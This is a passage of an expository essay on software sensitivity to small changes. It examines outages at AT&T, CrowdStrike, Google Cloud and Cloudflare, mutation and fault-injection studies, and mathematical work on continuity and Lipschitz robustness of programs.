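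The disruption then spread from switch to switch. Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995), a student paper based largely on press reports, explains that a recovered switch would send out its backlog of calls and so disable other switches. The network did not settle until 11:30 that night, nine hours later. Burke puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million and AT&T's losses at more than $60 million. Both figures are probably best taken as rough estimates.

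Burke also reconstructs the fault, a misplaced "break" in a program written in C. This instruction leaves the nearest enclosing loop or list of cases. If a certain storage area was still in use when a call arrived, the program should have continued through the case for incoming calls and prepared the call's data. The second call did harm only because the "break" made the program leave that case before preparing the right place for the next step to write, so that step wrote over other data.

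AT&T had added the faulty code in mid-December, in an update meant to let switches reach a backup signalling network more quickly. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) quotes the company's director of technology development as saying that all 114 switches of this type had the code. AT&T said it had tested the update rigorously and could not have predicted the combination of events. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note promoting a testing tool, argues that the testers can never have run the faulty branch, because they would have noticed the result. This is a plausible inference from the failure, not a record of the tests. Engineers ended the disruption by reducing the number of messages on the network, and restored the older program the next day.

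The security company CrowdStrike had a fault in its software for about five months before it caused any trouble. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches Windows computers for signs of attack, and the company often sends it small files of patterns to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of pattern introduced that February had 21 fields, but the part of the program that supplied values to compare with them supplied only 20. (In its shorter *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company wrote that the program expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which is the same mismatch seen from the other side.)

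The missing value did not matter at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program did not need to look up the value. Four updates between March and April worked normally, according to CrowdStrike's summary, excerpted on the website of the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file in which one pattern had something more specific in that field. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and accessed memory beyond the end of the list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines were caught in a loop of restarts.

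CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern with twelve automated cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. Another program checked each file before release, but it compared the file with the written definition, which listed 21 fields, rather than with what the Falcon program supplied. Checking the list's length before reading from it would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check within a week.

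Google's cloud services failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the program that crashed was Service Control, which checks whether each request has the necessary permissions and is within its quota. On 29 May Google had added code for extra quota checks, releasing it one region at a time. The release caused no problems because no policy yet used the new code. Then a policy with unintentionally blank fields entered the database. The new code tried to follow a reference to data that wasn't there, and Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

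Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new checks everywhere within forty. One large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Making each copy wait a random time before trying again would have prevented the overload. Google said the new code should have handled the error that started the outage, and that a setting to enable the code gradually would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

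### Trigger, latent fault and spread

| Failure | Trigger | Latent fault | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Two calls within a hundredth of a second, just after a switch recovered | A misplaced "break" | The same code in 114 switches, which disabled one another |
| Patriot, 1991 | More than 100 hours of running | A rounded value of 0.1, with the better routine missing in some places | One battery |
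| Ariane 5, 1996 | Horizontal velocity beyond Ariane 4's range | An unprotected conversion, and a rule to shut down after any error | An identical standby unit |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A specific pattern in one field | 20 values for 21 fields, and no check on the list's length | One file for millions of computers |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Blank fields in a policy | No handling of missing data | Copies worldwide within seconds |
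| Cloudflare, 2025 | A change of database permissions | An imprecise query, and no handling of the error at 200 features | A new file for the whole network every five minutes |

The number of machines affected is a poor measure of how sensitive software is to small changes. CrowdStrike's file crashed 8 million computers for the same reason, so the crashes are evidence of only one discontinuity. If the company had sent the file to a hundred computers first, the fault would have been just as abrupt, but few people would have heard of it. The damage was so widespread because every machine received the same program and the same data at nearly the same time.

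Two of these companies did introduce something gradually, but not the data that triggered the failure. Google released its new code region by region but sent the faulty policy everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster in stages, so the query produced a good file on some parts of the cluster and a bad one on others. Each new file, good or bad, went to the whole network. Traffic recovered and failed again every few minutes, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

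Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all distributed settings or data faster than code. Data that a program uses to decide what to do can make it follow an untested path, just as an edit to the program can. This applies to CrowdStrike's pattern files, which the company stressed are configuration data and not code. The companies had reasons to move quickly, since new attacks and bots appear constantly and Google's quotas apply worldwide. Delay can also cause harm, as it did when the Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran after its release.

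Whether the triggers count as small also depends on how one measures them. Most involved very little text or data. But CrowdStrike's July file was the first to use the 21st field, Google's policy was the first to use the new checks, and Ariane 5 was the first rocket to take the old routine past its limit. These changes were large if measured by whether they made the system do something new. Using that measure is hard because it requires knowing which parts of a system earlier use has already exercised. CrowdStrike could have found this out from its own test files, but it would have been much harder for AT&T, where the new element was a coincidence of timing.

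### The changes that nobody investigates

These six cases bear out the existence reading of Dijkstra's claim but not the frequency reading, since harmless changes don't lead to inquiries.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 small changes and 200 large ones in a year and has ten serious failures, eight after small changes and two after large ones. Someone who reads only the failure reports learns that small changes caused 80 per cent of the failures. But only one small change in 12,500 led to a failure, compared with one large change in 100.

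Even the share of failures that begin with something small is hard to estimate from well-known cases. People retell the story of a misplaced word that brought down a telephone network because the effect was so much larger than the cause. Failures with more ordinary causes attract less attention. In October 2026, for example, a loss of external electrical power at a data centre, rather than a small change to a program, triggered the failure of services in Google Cloud's London region.

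Investigators also decide how far back to trace the causes of a failure and which one to emphasise. One could blame the loss of Ariane 5 on a single unprotected conversion, on the rule that shut the processor down, or on the decision to leave the new trajectory out of the specification. The Board's own summary of the cause refers to errors in both specification and design, although the conversion alone would better illustrate how a small cause can have a large effect.

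The reports contain some harmless cases. Four CrowdStrike updates passed without trouble before a fifth caused crashes, and Google's new code caused no trouble for two weeks. By Burke's figures, AT&T carried more than 115 million calls a day, so roughly three billion calls went through in the month before its fault had any serious effect. These numbers can't be used as failure rates, because they come only from systems that eventually failed. But they show that a system with a serious fault can run normally for a long time, especially when normal operation never reaches the faulty instructions.

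*Embarrassments due to rounding error* lists incidents collected for a talk, beginning with the Patriot failure. It describes the number of reports as surprisingly small and includes the remark that, apart from some notable exceptions, the problems caused by rounding seemed minor. The short list might mean that rounding errors seldom do serious harm, or that people seldom trace the harm back to them. At Dhahran, people probably would not have traced the failure to rounding if the incoming missile had landed in the desert.

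## How often do small changes have large effects?

Failure reports leave out harmless changes, so researchers have measured how often changes cause harm by editing programs at random, disturbing values inside running programs and examining the change history of a commercial product. The share of harmless changes ranges from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers changed and how they checked for harm.

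### Random edits to code

*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2018) measured how often a program still works after a random edit. The researchers took 22 C programs, from sorting routines of about 30 lines to an audio encoder of 59,000, each with a set of tests that it passed. They produced mutants by deleting a statement, copying one to another place or swapping two. For each program, they made at least 200 mutants with each kind of edit in the source code, and as many in the assembly code, the processor instructions into which a compiler translates the source. They counted a mutant as neutral if it compiled and still passed every test.

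Schulte and colleagues edited only code that the tests ran, because an edit to any other code could not make a test fail. When several mutants compiled to the same instructions, they counted only one of them.

On average, 36.8 per cent of the mutants were neutral, and no program had fewer than 21.2 per cent. Schulte and colleagues took this as evidence against the common belief that software is brittle. But nearly two-thirds of the random edits stopped a program from compiling or made it fail a test. Some of those edits were not very small, because a statement in C can be an entire loop, and deleting it could remove many lines.

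Some edits do not change a program's output. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by dividing it into smaller and larger values and then sorting each part in the same way, so swapping the two instructions that sort the parts only changes which part is sorted first. Harmless edits can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues repeatedly edited a 175-instruction sorting program, keeping only versions that passed the tests, and ended with versions 250 edits away from the original.

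### Neutral mutants can still behave differently

The share of neutral mutants depends partly on how strict the tests are. Schulte and colleagues' tests for the sorting programs covered every instruction, and 26.7 per cent of those programs' mutants were neutral. The share was 29.8 per cent for a standard research collection with thousands of tests per program, and 43.7 per cent for ordinary software, whose tests covered about 38 per cent of the code on average. Schulte and colleagues considered these differences small, but some individual results are hard to explain without weak or unusual tests. For the audio encoder's assembly code, 22.1 per cent of mutants were neutral under one set of tests and 72.3 per cent under another.

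They also tried a deliberately weak test on bubble sort, another sorting program. It required only that a mutant compile and run without crashing, and 84.8 per cent passed, compared with about 26 per cent on the proper tests. So more than half of the mutants ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer.

Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral mutants of bubble sort by hand. All of them sorted correctly, but at most six could have been exact equivalents of the original. Twelve printed different spaces or line breaks, ten changed internal values without affecting the output, and six did unnecessary work. The different spacing wouldn't matter to someone reading the sorted numbers, but it might affect another program that takes them as input. Exact equivalents are probably uncommon in general. Schulte and colleagues found that exact equivalents made up between 6 and 10 per cent of mutants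 in four earlier papers that used a different set of edits.

In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral mutants of each program, holding back the tests that would expose the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one neutral mutant was free of one of the bugs. The researchers suggested using such mutants to repair software, but the result also means that a mutant can match the original on every available test and differ from it on a new one. The differences here were improvements because the held-back tests checked only for the planted bugs.

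Tests of a program's output usually don't measure its speed. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) warned in *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!* that changing a seemingly harmless detail of an experiment can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about computer performance. For example, a setting that only moves a program's data to other memory addresses can affect how quickly the processor accesses that data without changing the output.

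### Disturbing a running program

In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) started from Dijkstra's sentence about single bits and studied changes to a program's state. They compared his view of a correct program to a ball on top of a hill, which rolls down at the slightest push. They wanted to know whether programs sometimes behave more like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back.

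The study used ten Java programs of between 42 and 568 lines whose output could be checked exactly. An encryption program passed, for example, if decrypting its output gave back the original message. Each run changed one value once, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by swapping true and false. On a fixed set of inputs, the runs covered every place in the code where such a value occurred and every time the program used it there. Of the 2,917,701 runs, 67.76 per cent gave a correct output.

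This overall figure depends heavily on the mix of runs. The disturbance was an added 1 in 86 per cent of runs, and programs with long loops contributed far more runs than others. If every program counts equally, the average is 66 per cent for an added 1 and 37 per cent for a switched true-or-false value, though individual programs differed widely.

| Program | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after switching true and false |
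|---|---|---|
| Edge detector for images | 94% | 72% |
| Root finder for equations | 90% | 84% |
| Quicksort | 77% | 47% |
| Text compression | 76% | 0.8% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| MD5 | 29% | 1% |

MD5 did worst when 1 was added to a whole number, as expected of a hash function like SHA-256. Switching true and false did more damage than adding 1 in all ten programs, probably because these values often decide which path a program takes or whether a loop continues. The effect also depended on where the change was made. Of the 41 places where Quicksort used whole numbers, adding 1 always spoiled the result in three and never did in 19.

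Danglot and colleagues examined the most resistant places and found seven reasons why an output stayed correct. Sometimes the program had a free choice, as when quicksort picks the value it uses to divide a list. Sometimes a different path through the program led to the same result. The root finder improves its estimate step by step, so a disturbance usually only delayed it. The edge detector averages the brightness of neighbouring points, which smoothed out a small error in one of them. When a disturbance hid one of the given numbers, the sudoku solver nearly always found the same solution without it.

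Another reason was spare capacity. If adding 1 to a value made a table one row too large, the extra row stayed empty and did no harm. Subtracting 1 from the same value was an equally small change, but it made the table too small, and the program failed every time.

The seventh reason was a weakness of the experiment. MD5 could often skip some steps of a loop without harm only because the test messages had 100 characters. When Danglot and colleagues tried a message of 10,000 characters, the same disturbance made the result wrong. They therefore warned that their rates may be too high. The programs were also small, and adding 1 is a milder disturbance than flipping a high-order bit.

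### How errors disappear

Software engineers use the term "failed disruption propagation" when an error changes a program's internal values but not its output. For example, a program might check whether a number from 0 to 255 is at least 100, and a fault might add 1 to the number just before the check. Changing 98 to 99 or 150 to 151 doesn't affect the result. The result changes only if the original number was 99. If all 256 numbers are equally likely, the error doesn't affect the output 255 times out of 256.

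The check takes in eight bits and returns one, so it cannot pass on most differences between inputs. Likewise, a one-cent error on most orders doesn't affect the delivery charge that changes at 50 euros. But some errors often change the check's answer. Flipping the highest bit, which is worth 128, changes the answer for 200 of the 256 numbers. If the number is nearly always 99, adding 1 will nearly always change the answer.

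Ordinary arithmetic discards information too. Langdon (2022) gives the example of 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*. Both equal 8, so the original pair cannot be recovered from the sum.

In *Software Robustness*, Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021) proposed a general theory based on entropy, a measure of how much information a value carries. In their theory, an error can disappear only if later code loses information, and the more it loses, the more likely the error is to disappear. The first claim holds because a step that loses no information, such as adding 7, always turns different inputs into different outputs, so it can't remove an error.

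The second part can only be a tendency. The chaotic rule that replaces $x$ with $4x(1-x)$ loses information at every step, since 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.84, but it still makes small differences grow on average.

In his 2022 experiment, Langdon bred ten programs to produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. He used genetic programming, which recombines programs at random and keeps the more successful ones. He then replaced intermediate results with random numbers, more than nine million times in all, and 99.7 per cent of the outputs did not change. Adding just 1 to the intermediate results gave much the same outcome. The chance that an error was still visible fell about a hundredfold over 14 to 23 nested operations. The size of an error made little difference because of how the operations stopped errors. Multiplying by zero, for example, removes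 any error in the other number, however large.

These programs are weak evidence for Langdon's conclusion that software in general is not fragile. He let them grow for 1,000 generations without a size limit, and the largest reached 131,159 elements, for a task that takes a person a few lines of code. An error in such a program can easily occur in a part that doesn't affect the answer.

In a later study, *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024), Langdon made random edits to a human-written image-processing program in C. More than 53 per cent of the mutants compiled and produced the same output as the original. He attributed only about 10 per cent to failed disruption propagation, where the edited code ran and changed the program's data or its path but not its output. The other neutral edits presumably never ran, or ran without changing anything. Excluding errors that the program itself detected,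 almost none of the changes more than 30 nested functions deep affected the output.

The same process makes faults harder to find. Langdon points out that an error may fade before it reaches anything a tester can observe, and still affect a customer later. The wildcards in CrowdStrike's early pattern files similarly hid the missing value.

### One-line changes by programmers

Programmers don't normally edit code at random. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry studied real changes after a well-known figure in the industry claimed that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They used about ten years of change records from a subsystem of the 5ESS telephone switch that had nearly two million lines of code. They grouped the edits by file and by request into 72,258 changes, nearly 10 per cent of which affected a single line.

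The researchers identified faulty changes by looking for lines that programmers had later changed again. If the description of the later change included words such as "fix" or "bug", they assumed that the earlier change had introduced an error. By this method, fewer than 4 per cent of one-line changes were faulty. The rate was 2 per cent for inserting a line and nearly 5 per cent for modifying one. For changes of more than 500 lines, it was close to 50 per cent.

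The method can undercount errors, because it misses any that programmers repaired on a different line or never noticed. It can also overcount them, because a later repair to the changed line may have fixed an older fault. Purushothaman and Perry looked at some examples and decided that they could ignore the overcounting. They also wrote that nearly 40 per cent of bug fixes introduced further bugs, but that figure seems to cover only fixes to lines that someone later changed again, so it isn't comparable with the 4 per cent.

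The rate is probably low in large part because programmers check their changes. Purushothaman and Perry credited the project's code inspections. Programmers also tend to fix an edit that doesn't compile before they record it, so a change history will lack many of the failures that Schulte and colleagues counted.

### Why the rates cannot be combined

| Small change | Evidence that it was harmless | Share harmless |
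|---|---|---|
| Random edit to code covered by tests, 22 programs | The program compiles and passes its tests | 36.8% |
| Random edit to an image-processing program | The program compiles and its output is identical | Over 53% |
| One value disturbed once, ten small programs | An exact check accepts the output | 67.8% |
| Random number inserted into programs bred by computer | The output is unchanged | 99.7% |
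| One-line change by a telephone-switch programmer | No later repair to the same line | Over 96% |

An average of these figures would not describe any change that someone might make. A company that wants to know the risk of its next one-line update can learn something from the telephone switch, particularly if it inspects code in a similar way. It can learn little from random edits, which nobody would release. Someone worried about radiation flipping bits in memory can learn more from the random edits than from the telephone switch, because radiation flips bits at random.

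The studies report what share of small changes did detectable harm or made a detectable difference, but none measured how large the effects were, so they don't show how many were large. A mutant fails a test whether it gets one digit wrong or deletes a customer's files. A one-line change can also have a large effect without causing an error, for example by switching on a new feature.

They are still enough to reject the frequency reading of Dijkstra's claim as a general rule. In Danglot and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of the disturbances left the output correct, so at most about one-third could have had a large effect. The frequency reading may hold for particular programs and changes, though. Switching true and false nearly always spoiled the results of the text compression, linear regression and MD5 programs, and roughly three-quarters of random edits to the sorting programs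 made them fail.

### The average and the worst case

A short program in Danglot and colleagues' paper shows how small changes can be harmless nearly every time but occasionally have a large effect. The program counts down from a starting number to 1 and divides each number by 4, ignoring the remainder. Each bit of its result is 1 if that bit is 1 in any of the answers. Starting from 63, it gives 15.

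Danglot and colleagues added 1 to the counter for a single step, and tried this at every step for a range of starting numbers up to 100. Only five of the 4,950 runs gave a wrong result. These runs started from 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, and in each the 1 was added at the first step. Each of these numbers is one less than a power of two, so adding 1 switches on a higher bit that no later number in the countdown has. With 63, the result becomes 31 instead of 15. The average error over all 4,950 runs is about 0.006, but the largest is 16. A random sample of 100 runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no errors.

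A low error rate can also produce many errors when there are many changes. If each one-line change independently had a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, a hundred of them would include at least one error about 98 per cent of the time. Small changes are common enough for this to matter. Riehle reports in *The dominance of small code contributions* that one line was the most common size among more than eight million contributions to open-source software, accounting for over 12 per cent of them.

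Such errors can vary greatly in cost. Purushothaman and Perry mention a case, described by the software author Gerald Weinberg, in which changing one character cost a company 1.6 billion dollars. Riehle's sample contains about a million one-line contributions. If one of them had caused a loss of that size and the rest had cost nothing, the average cost would be about 1,600 dollars per change. Almost any much smaller sample would have missed that one change and put the average at zero.

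## Can a metric tie small changes to small effects?

Dijkstra denied that there is any meaningful metric under which small changes have small effects. Testing this claim requires mathematics, and the result is quite different for changes to a program's input than for changes to the program itself.

### Metrics that succeed too easily

A metric that fits Dijkstra's description is easy to find if it does not have to be useful. One such metric puts any two different things at distance 1, which meets all three conditions for a metric. Every change then has size 1 and no effect is larger than 1, so every program has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But under this metric, correcting a spelling mistake in an error message is as large a change as replacing the whole program.

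Every function of whole numbers is continuous under their ordinary distance because, as with bit strings, the only arbitrarily small change is no change at all. The delivery charge that drops from 6 euros to nothing at 50 euros is therefore continuous when amounts are counted in whole cents, even though it falls from 600 to 0 as the order rises from 4,999 to 5,000. Only its Lipschitz constant of 600 shows the jump.

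For changes to programs, a more promising idea is to measure behaviour instead of text. Let the distance between two programs $P$ and $Q$ be the largest difference between their outputs on any input $x$:

$$d(P,Q)=\max_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Under this definition of distance, a program that adds 1 to its input and a program that adds 3 are 2 apart. Two programs that give the same output for every input are at distance zero even if their code differs, so this is a metric on behaviours, not on texts. Small changes have small effects by definition, because the size of a change is measured by its effect.

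No procedure can compute this distance for every pair of programs. For any program $M$, we can write a program $Q$ that receives a whole number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $M$ has finished by then and 0 if it has not. Let $P$ be a program that always returns 0. If $M$ never finishes, $P$ and $Q$ always agree and their distance is 0. If $M$ finishes after, say, 5,000 steps, $Q$ returns 1 for every $n$ from 5,000 upward and the distance is 1. A procedure that computed the distance could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

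Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, the property is undecidable, meaning no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

This does not rule out comparing particular programs, which is often easy. If the inputs have a fixed size, one could try them all, but two 64-bit numbers have about $3.4\times10^{38}$ combinations, which would take more than $10^{22}$ years to test at a billion a second. Even with a faster computer, a programmer using the behavioural distance would have to find out what the edited program does in order to know whether the edit is small, and that is what the metric was supposed to predict.

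### A smooth curve through every program

In *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions* (1991), DeMillo and Lipton treated a software system as a rule that takes a machine from each state to the next. They proved that for every such rule there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on all legal states and has exactly the same complexity. They suggested that nothing in principle prevents engineers from applying classical analysis to software. Their view had changed somewhat since *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, written earlier with Alan Perlis, in which they counted the absence of continuity among the obstacles to formal verification.

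A simple example shows how such a function can exist. Exclusive or takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The smooth function $x+y-2xy$ gives the same answers for bits, and it is also defined for values a bit can't have, such as $x=0.3$.

The curve leaves the differences in behaviour between neighbouring legal states unchanged. The delivery charge still falls by 600 cents between two orders one cent apart, so any smooth curve through both points must have a slope of at least 600 somewhere between them. The curve lets an engineer use calculus, but she still can't infer from a test of one legal state what will happen in the next unless she knows how steep the curve is, and she can't learn that from the curve's existence alone.

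DeMillo and Lipton's result is also about states, whereas many people who call software discontinuous are thinking of edits. Foo (1993) reports in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"* that a referee raised this objection, arguing that the discontinuity lay in the large changes of behaviour that follow small changes of code. DeMillo and Lipton replied that this notion was vague. Foo accepted their result but thought that a more natural measure could replace the vague notion and keep the intuition behind it. The referee had a point, because the smooth function does not address edits. DeMillo and Lipton did too, because anyone who calls an edit small and its effect large needs some measure of each.

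### Branches that meet

A metric works much better for changes to input. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) began with Parnas's statement that the functions describing software are not continuous, and argued that many everyday programs are exceptions.

Chaudhuri and colleagues first gave each type of data a metric. The distance between two numbers is the difference between them. The distance between two lists of the same length is the largest difference between corresponding items, so (3, 8) and (4, 6) are 2 apart. Lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. For programs with several inputs and outputs, they considered one input and one output at a time and held the other inputs fixed.

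Branches are the main obstacle to proving that a program is continuous. Chaudhuri and colleagues dealt with them by generalising the proof that the absolute value function is continuous. A branching program is continuous if each path is continuous and the paths give the same result wherever an arbitrarily small change could flip the condition. One of their examples halves $x$ if $x$ is greater than 2 and otherwise returns $-5x+11$. The condition can flip only at 2, where both formulas give 1, so the program is continuous.

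The delivery charge fails this test because one path gives 6 euros at the boundary and the other gives nothing. The shop could repair it by charging 6 euros on orders up to 44 euros and, on orders between 44 and 50 euros, whatever brings the total to 50. The paths would then agree at both boundaries. The original jump came from the shop's choice of pricing rule, not from the computer.

Even if each round of a loop is continuous, a small change in the input may make the loop stop a round earlier or later. A proof that the loop is continuous must therefore also show that, wherever a small change could affect when the loop stops, an extra round would not change the result.

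Continuity alone is too weak for most practical purposes. Squaring a number is continuous, but no Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, because the same change has a larger effect on larger numbers. Moving from 1,000 to 1,001 changes the result by 2,001. In *Proving Programs Robust*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues therefore combined two checks. If a program is continuous, and no single path through it magnifies a change more than $K$ times, then the whole program has a Lipschitz constant of $K$. As the input moves gradually from one value to another, the output moves at most $K$ times as far while the program stays on one path, and it doesn't jump when the program switches paths. The example with $x/2$ and $-5x+11$ has slopes of one half and minus five, so its constant is 5.

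### The distance and the route

Sorting involves many branches, but it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If every number in a list changes by at most 0.2, every number in the sorted list also changes by at most 0.2. For example, the list 3.0, 3.1, 7.0 is already sorted. If its numbers change to 3.2, 2.9 and 7.1, the sorted list becomes 2.9, 3.2, 7.1. The value in each position has changed by only 0.1, even though the first two numbers have swapped places.

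To prove this, we start with three numbers in the list that are no larger than the third-smallest. After the change, those three are at most 0.2 above the third-smallest number's original value, so the new third-smallest number is too. The same argument, starting from the new list, shows that the third-smallest number can't fall by more than 0.2 either.

But this holds only for the numbers. If they are race times and the program prints the runners' names, a change of a hundredth of a second can put a different name at the top.

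Programs that find the shortest way through a road network behave similarly. Suppose two roads connect a pair of towns, one 10.0 kilometres long and the other 10.1, and roadworks lengthen the first by 0.2 kilometres. The shortest distance rises by only 0.1 kilometres, to 10.1, but the shortest route switches entirely to the other road. If the roadworks had added only 0.05 kilometres, the distance would have risen by 0.05 and the route would have stayed the same. The shortest distance is a continuous function of the road lengths, but the shortest route changes abruptly at the point where the two roads are equally long.

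No other metric on routes can prevent this. Chaudhuri and colleagues put different routes infinitely far apart, but any metric has to put them a nonzero distance apart, and near a tie an arbitrarily small change in length can switch the result from one route to the other.

A driver who ignores the new recommendation drives 10.2 kilometres instead of 10.1, so the jump hardly matters if the driver cares only about distance. If no route changes in length by more than $\varepsilon$, the old route is at most $2\varepsilon$ longer than the new shortest one, because the old route can grow by at most $\varepsilon$ and its best rival can shrink by at most $\varepsilon$. But for a shopkeeper on the first road, the change of 0.2 kilometres may divert all the passing trade. In any program that picks the option with the best score, the best score changes gradually as the scores change, but the choice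 can switch abruptly.

A single program's output can also change gradually with one input and abruptly with another. The knapsack problem is to choose the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a budget. Suppose a charity has 10,000 euros and can fund a project that costs 10,000 and helps 500 people or one that costs 4,000 and helps 150. If the estimates of people helped each change by at most 10, the best total changes by at most 20. But if the first project costs one euro more, the charity can no longer afford it, and the best total falls from 500 to 150.

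| Computation | What changes | Output | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The numbers in the list | The sorted numbers | 1 |
| Shortest path | The lengths of $N$ roads | The shortest distance | $N$ |
| Shortest path | The lengths of $N$ roads | The route | None |
| Knapsack | The values of $N$ items | The best total value | $N$ |
| Knapsack | The costs or the budget | The best total value | None |

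The constant $N$ for shortest distances is a worst case, in which the route uses every road and all of them become longer at once.

### How far the proofs reach

Chaudhuri and colleagues built a tool that applies their rules and tried it on 13 algorithms. It proved 11 of them continuous, including three sorting methods and three shortest-path methods, but it could not handle quicksort. For nine of the 11, it also found the best possible Lipschitz constant. For one shortest-path method, it could prove only $N^2$ where the true constant is $N$. On a network of 100 roads, it would guarantee a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, so the guarantee would be correct but of little use.

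These results do not show how common continuity is, because the researchers chose algorithms they already knew to be continuous. They acknowledged that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but hoped to find continuous modules within larger programs.

One of the 11 was Dijkstra's own shortest-path algorithm. It records the shortest distance found so far to each place. It repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed place and checks whether going through it shortens the way to any neighbour. When two places are almost equally near, a tiny change in a road's length can reverse the order in which the algorithm processes them, and its records after that step may differ considerably. Once it has processed both, the order no longer matters. The tool therefore had to treat all tied places as one group, and the programmer sometimes had to help identify the groups. A program's intermediate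 steps can thus change abruptly even when its result changes gradually, so someone who looks only at the steps will overestimate its sensitivity.

Both of these papers assume that computers store real numbers with infinite precision. Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, asked what happens when they don't. Dividing a number by 16 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/16. On a machine that can store only multiples of $2^{-32}$ and always rounds down, the inputs $1$ and $1-2^{-32}$ produce results that are also $2^{-32}$ apart. Rounding has therefore raised the constant from 1/16 to 1. Gazeau and colleagues proposed a looser condition with a fixed allowance $\varepsilon$:

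$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le k\,|x-y| + \varepsilon.$$

The division satisfies this condition with $k=1/16$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-32}$. A program that searches for an answer in steps of a thousandth also satisfies it, although its output can only jump from one step to the next. An engineer who needs two decimal places will not mind jumps of a thousandth, so for practical purposes this condition is probably a better definition than continuity.

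### Why exact real numbers rule out jumps

If computers worked with exact real numbers, jumps like the one in the delivery charge could not occur. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a program can receive one only as a series of ever closer approximations, such as within a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. To give an answer within some tolerance, the program must stop reading at some point. Any other number that fits the approximations read so far leads to the same provisional answer, so the exact answers for the two numbers differ by at most twice the tolerance. Inputs that are close enough therefore give outputs that are close, which is the definition of continuity. Every computable function on the real numbers is thus continuous, which is a basic theorem of computable analysis.

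A program that should return 0 for numbers below 3 and 1 from 3 upward fails when the input is exactly 3. Every approximation of the input leaves open the possibility that it is slightly smaller than 3, so the program can never safely return either answer and waits forever, much like Lamport's undecided ass.

The theorem does not apply to actual programs because their numbers have finitely many digits. A program that has read all 64 bits of a floating-point number has read the entire input, so it can treat 3 differently from the next number below it, about 2.9999999999999996. If the number came from a sensor, though, measurement and rounding have already determined which side of 3 it fell on, so the program's decision is exact only for the stored number, not for the quantity the sensor measured.

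The theorem also does not apply to the exact real numbers that Chaudhuri and colleagues assumed, because their model lets a program compare two such numbers perfectly in a single step. No machine can do this from approximations. This exact comparison is why a branch can still cause a jump in their model.

### Distances between texts

Many programs process text, where it isn't obvious what half a change would be. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta studied finite-state transducers in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (2014). A finite-state transducer is a simple machine that reads a text one letter at a time and writes letters as it goes. Its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in.

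Even such a simple machine can be extremely sensitive. One of their examples in effect stores the first letter it reads and writes it again at every later step. Given a thousand a's, it writes a thousand a's. Changing the first letter to b makes it write a thousand b's, so two inputs at Hamming distance 1 have outputs at Hamming distance 1,000. Since the text can be any length, no Lipschitz constant is large enough. Another of their machines differs only in what it writes, yet changing one letter of its input changes just one letter of its output.

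Henzinger and colleagues asked whether a computer could tell such machines apart. It can if a machine writes exactly one letter for each letter it reads, and the time needed to check any proposed constant $K$ grows only as a fixed power of the machine's size. If a machine may write several letters at a step or none, the question is undecidable for any fixed $K$.

Their proof uses a puzzle with dominoes, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player can reuse dominoes and must lay out a row in which the top words and the bottom words spell the same text. No procedure can decide for every set of dominoes whether this is possible. Henzinger and colleagues designed a transducer that reads a row of dominoes and writes either the top or the bottom text, and they chose the distances so that the transducer exceeds a constant of 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

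For finite texts and distances of the Hamming type, a computer can decide whether any constant exists and, if so, calculate one that works. But it can't always tell whether a given smaller constant would also work. The calculated constant is usually enough for an engineer, because a constant larger than necessary still gives a valid guarantee.

Programmers can also make a program's sensitivity explicit when they write it. Programming languages use types, which are labels that mark a value as a number, text or something else. Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce designed a system in which a function's type also includes a constant that limits how much the function can magnify a difference in its input. If a function with a constant of 2 passes its result to one with a constant of 3, the compiler calculates a constant of 6 for the combination. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the system handles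 lists and similar data well but gives an infinite constant to any program with a conditional branch.

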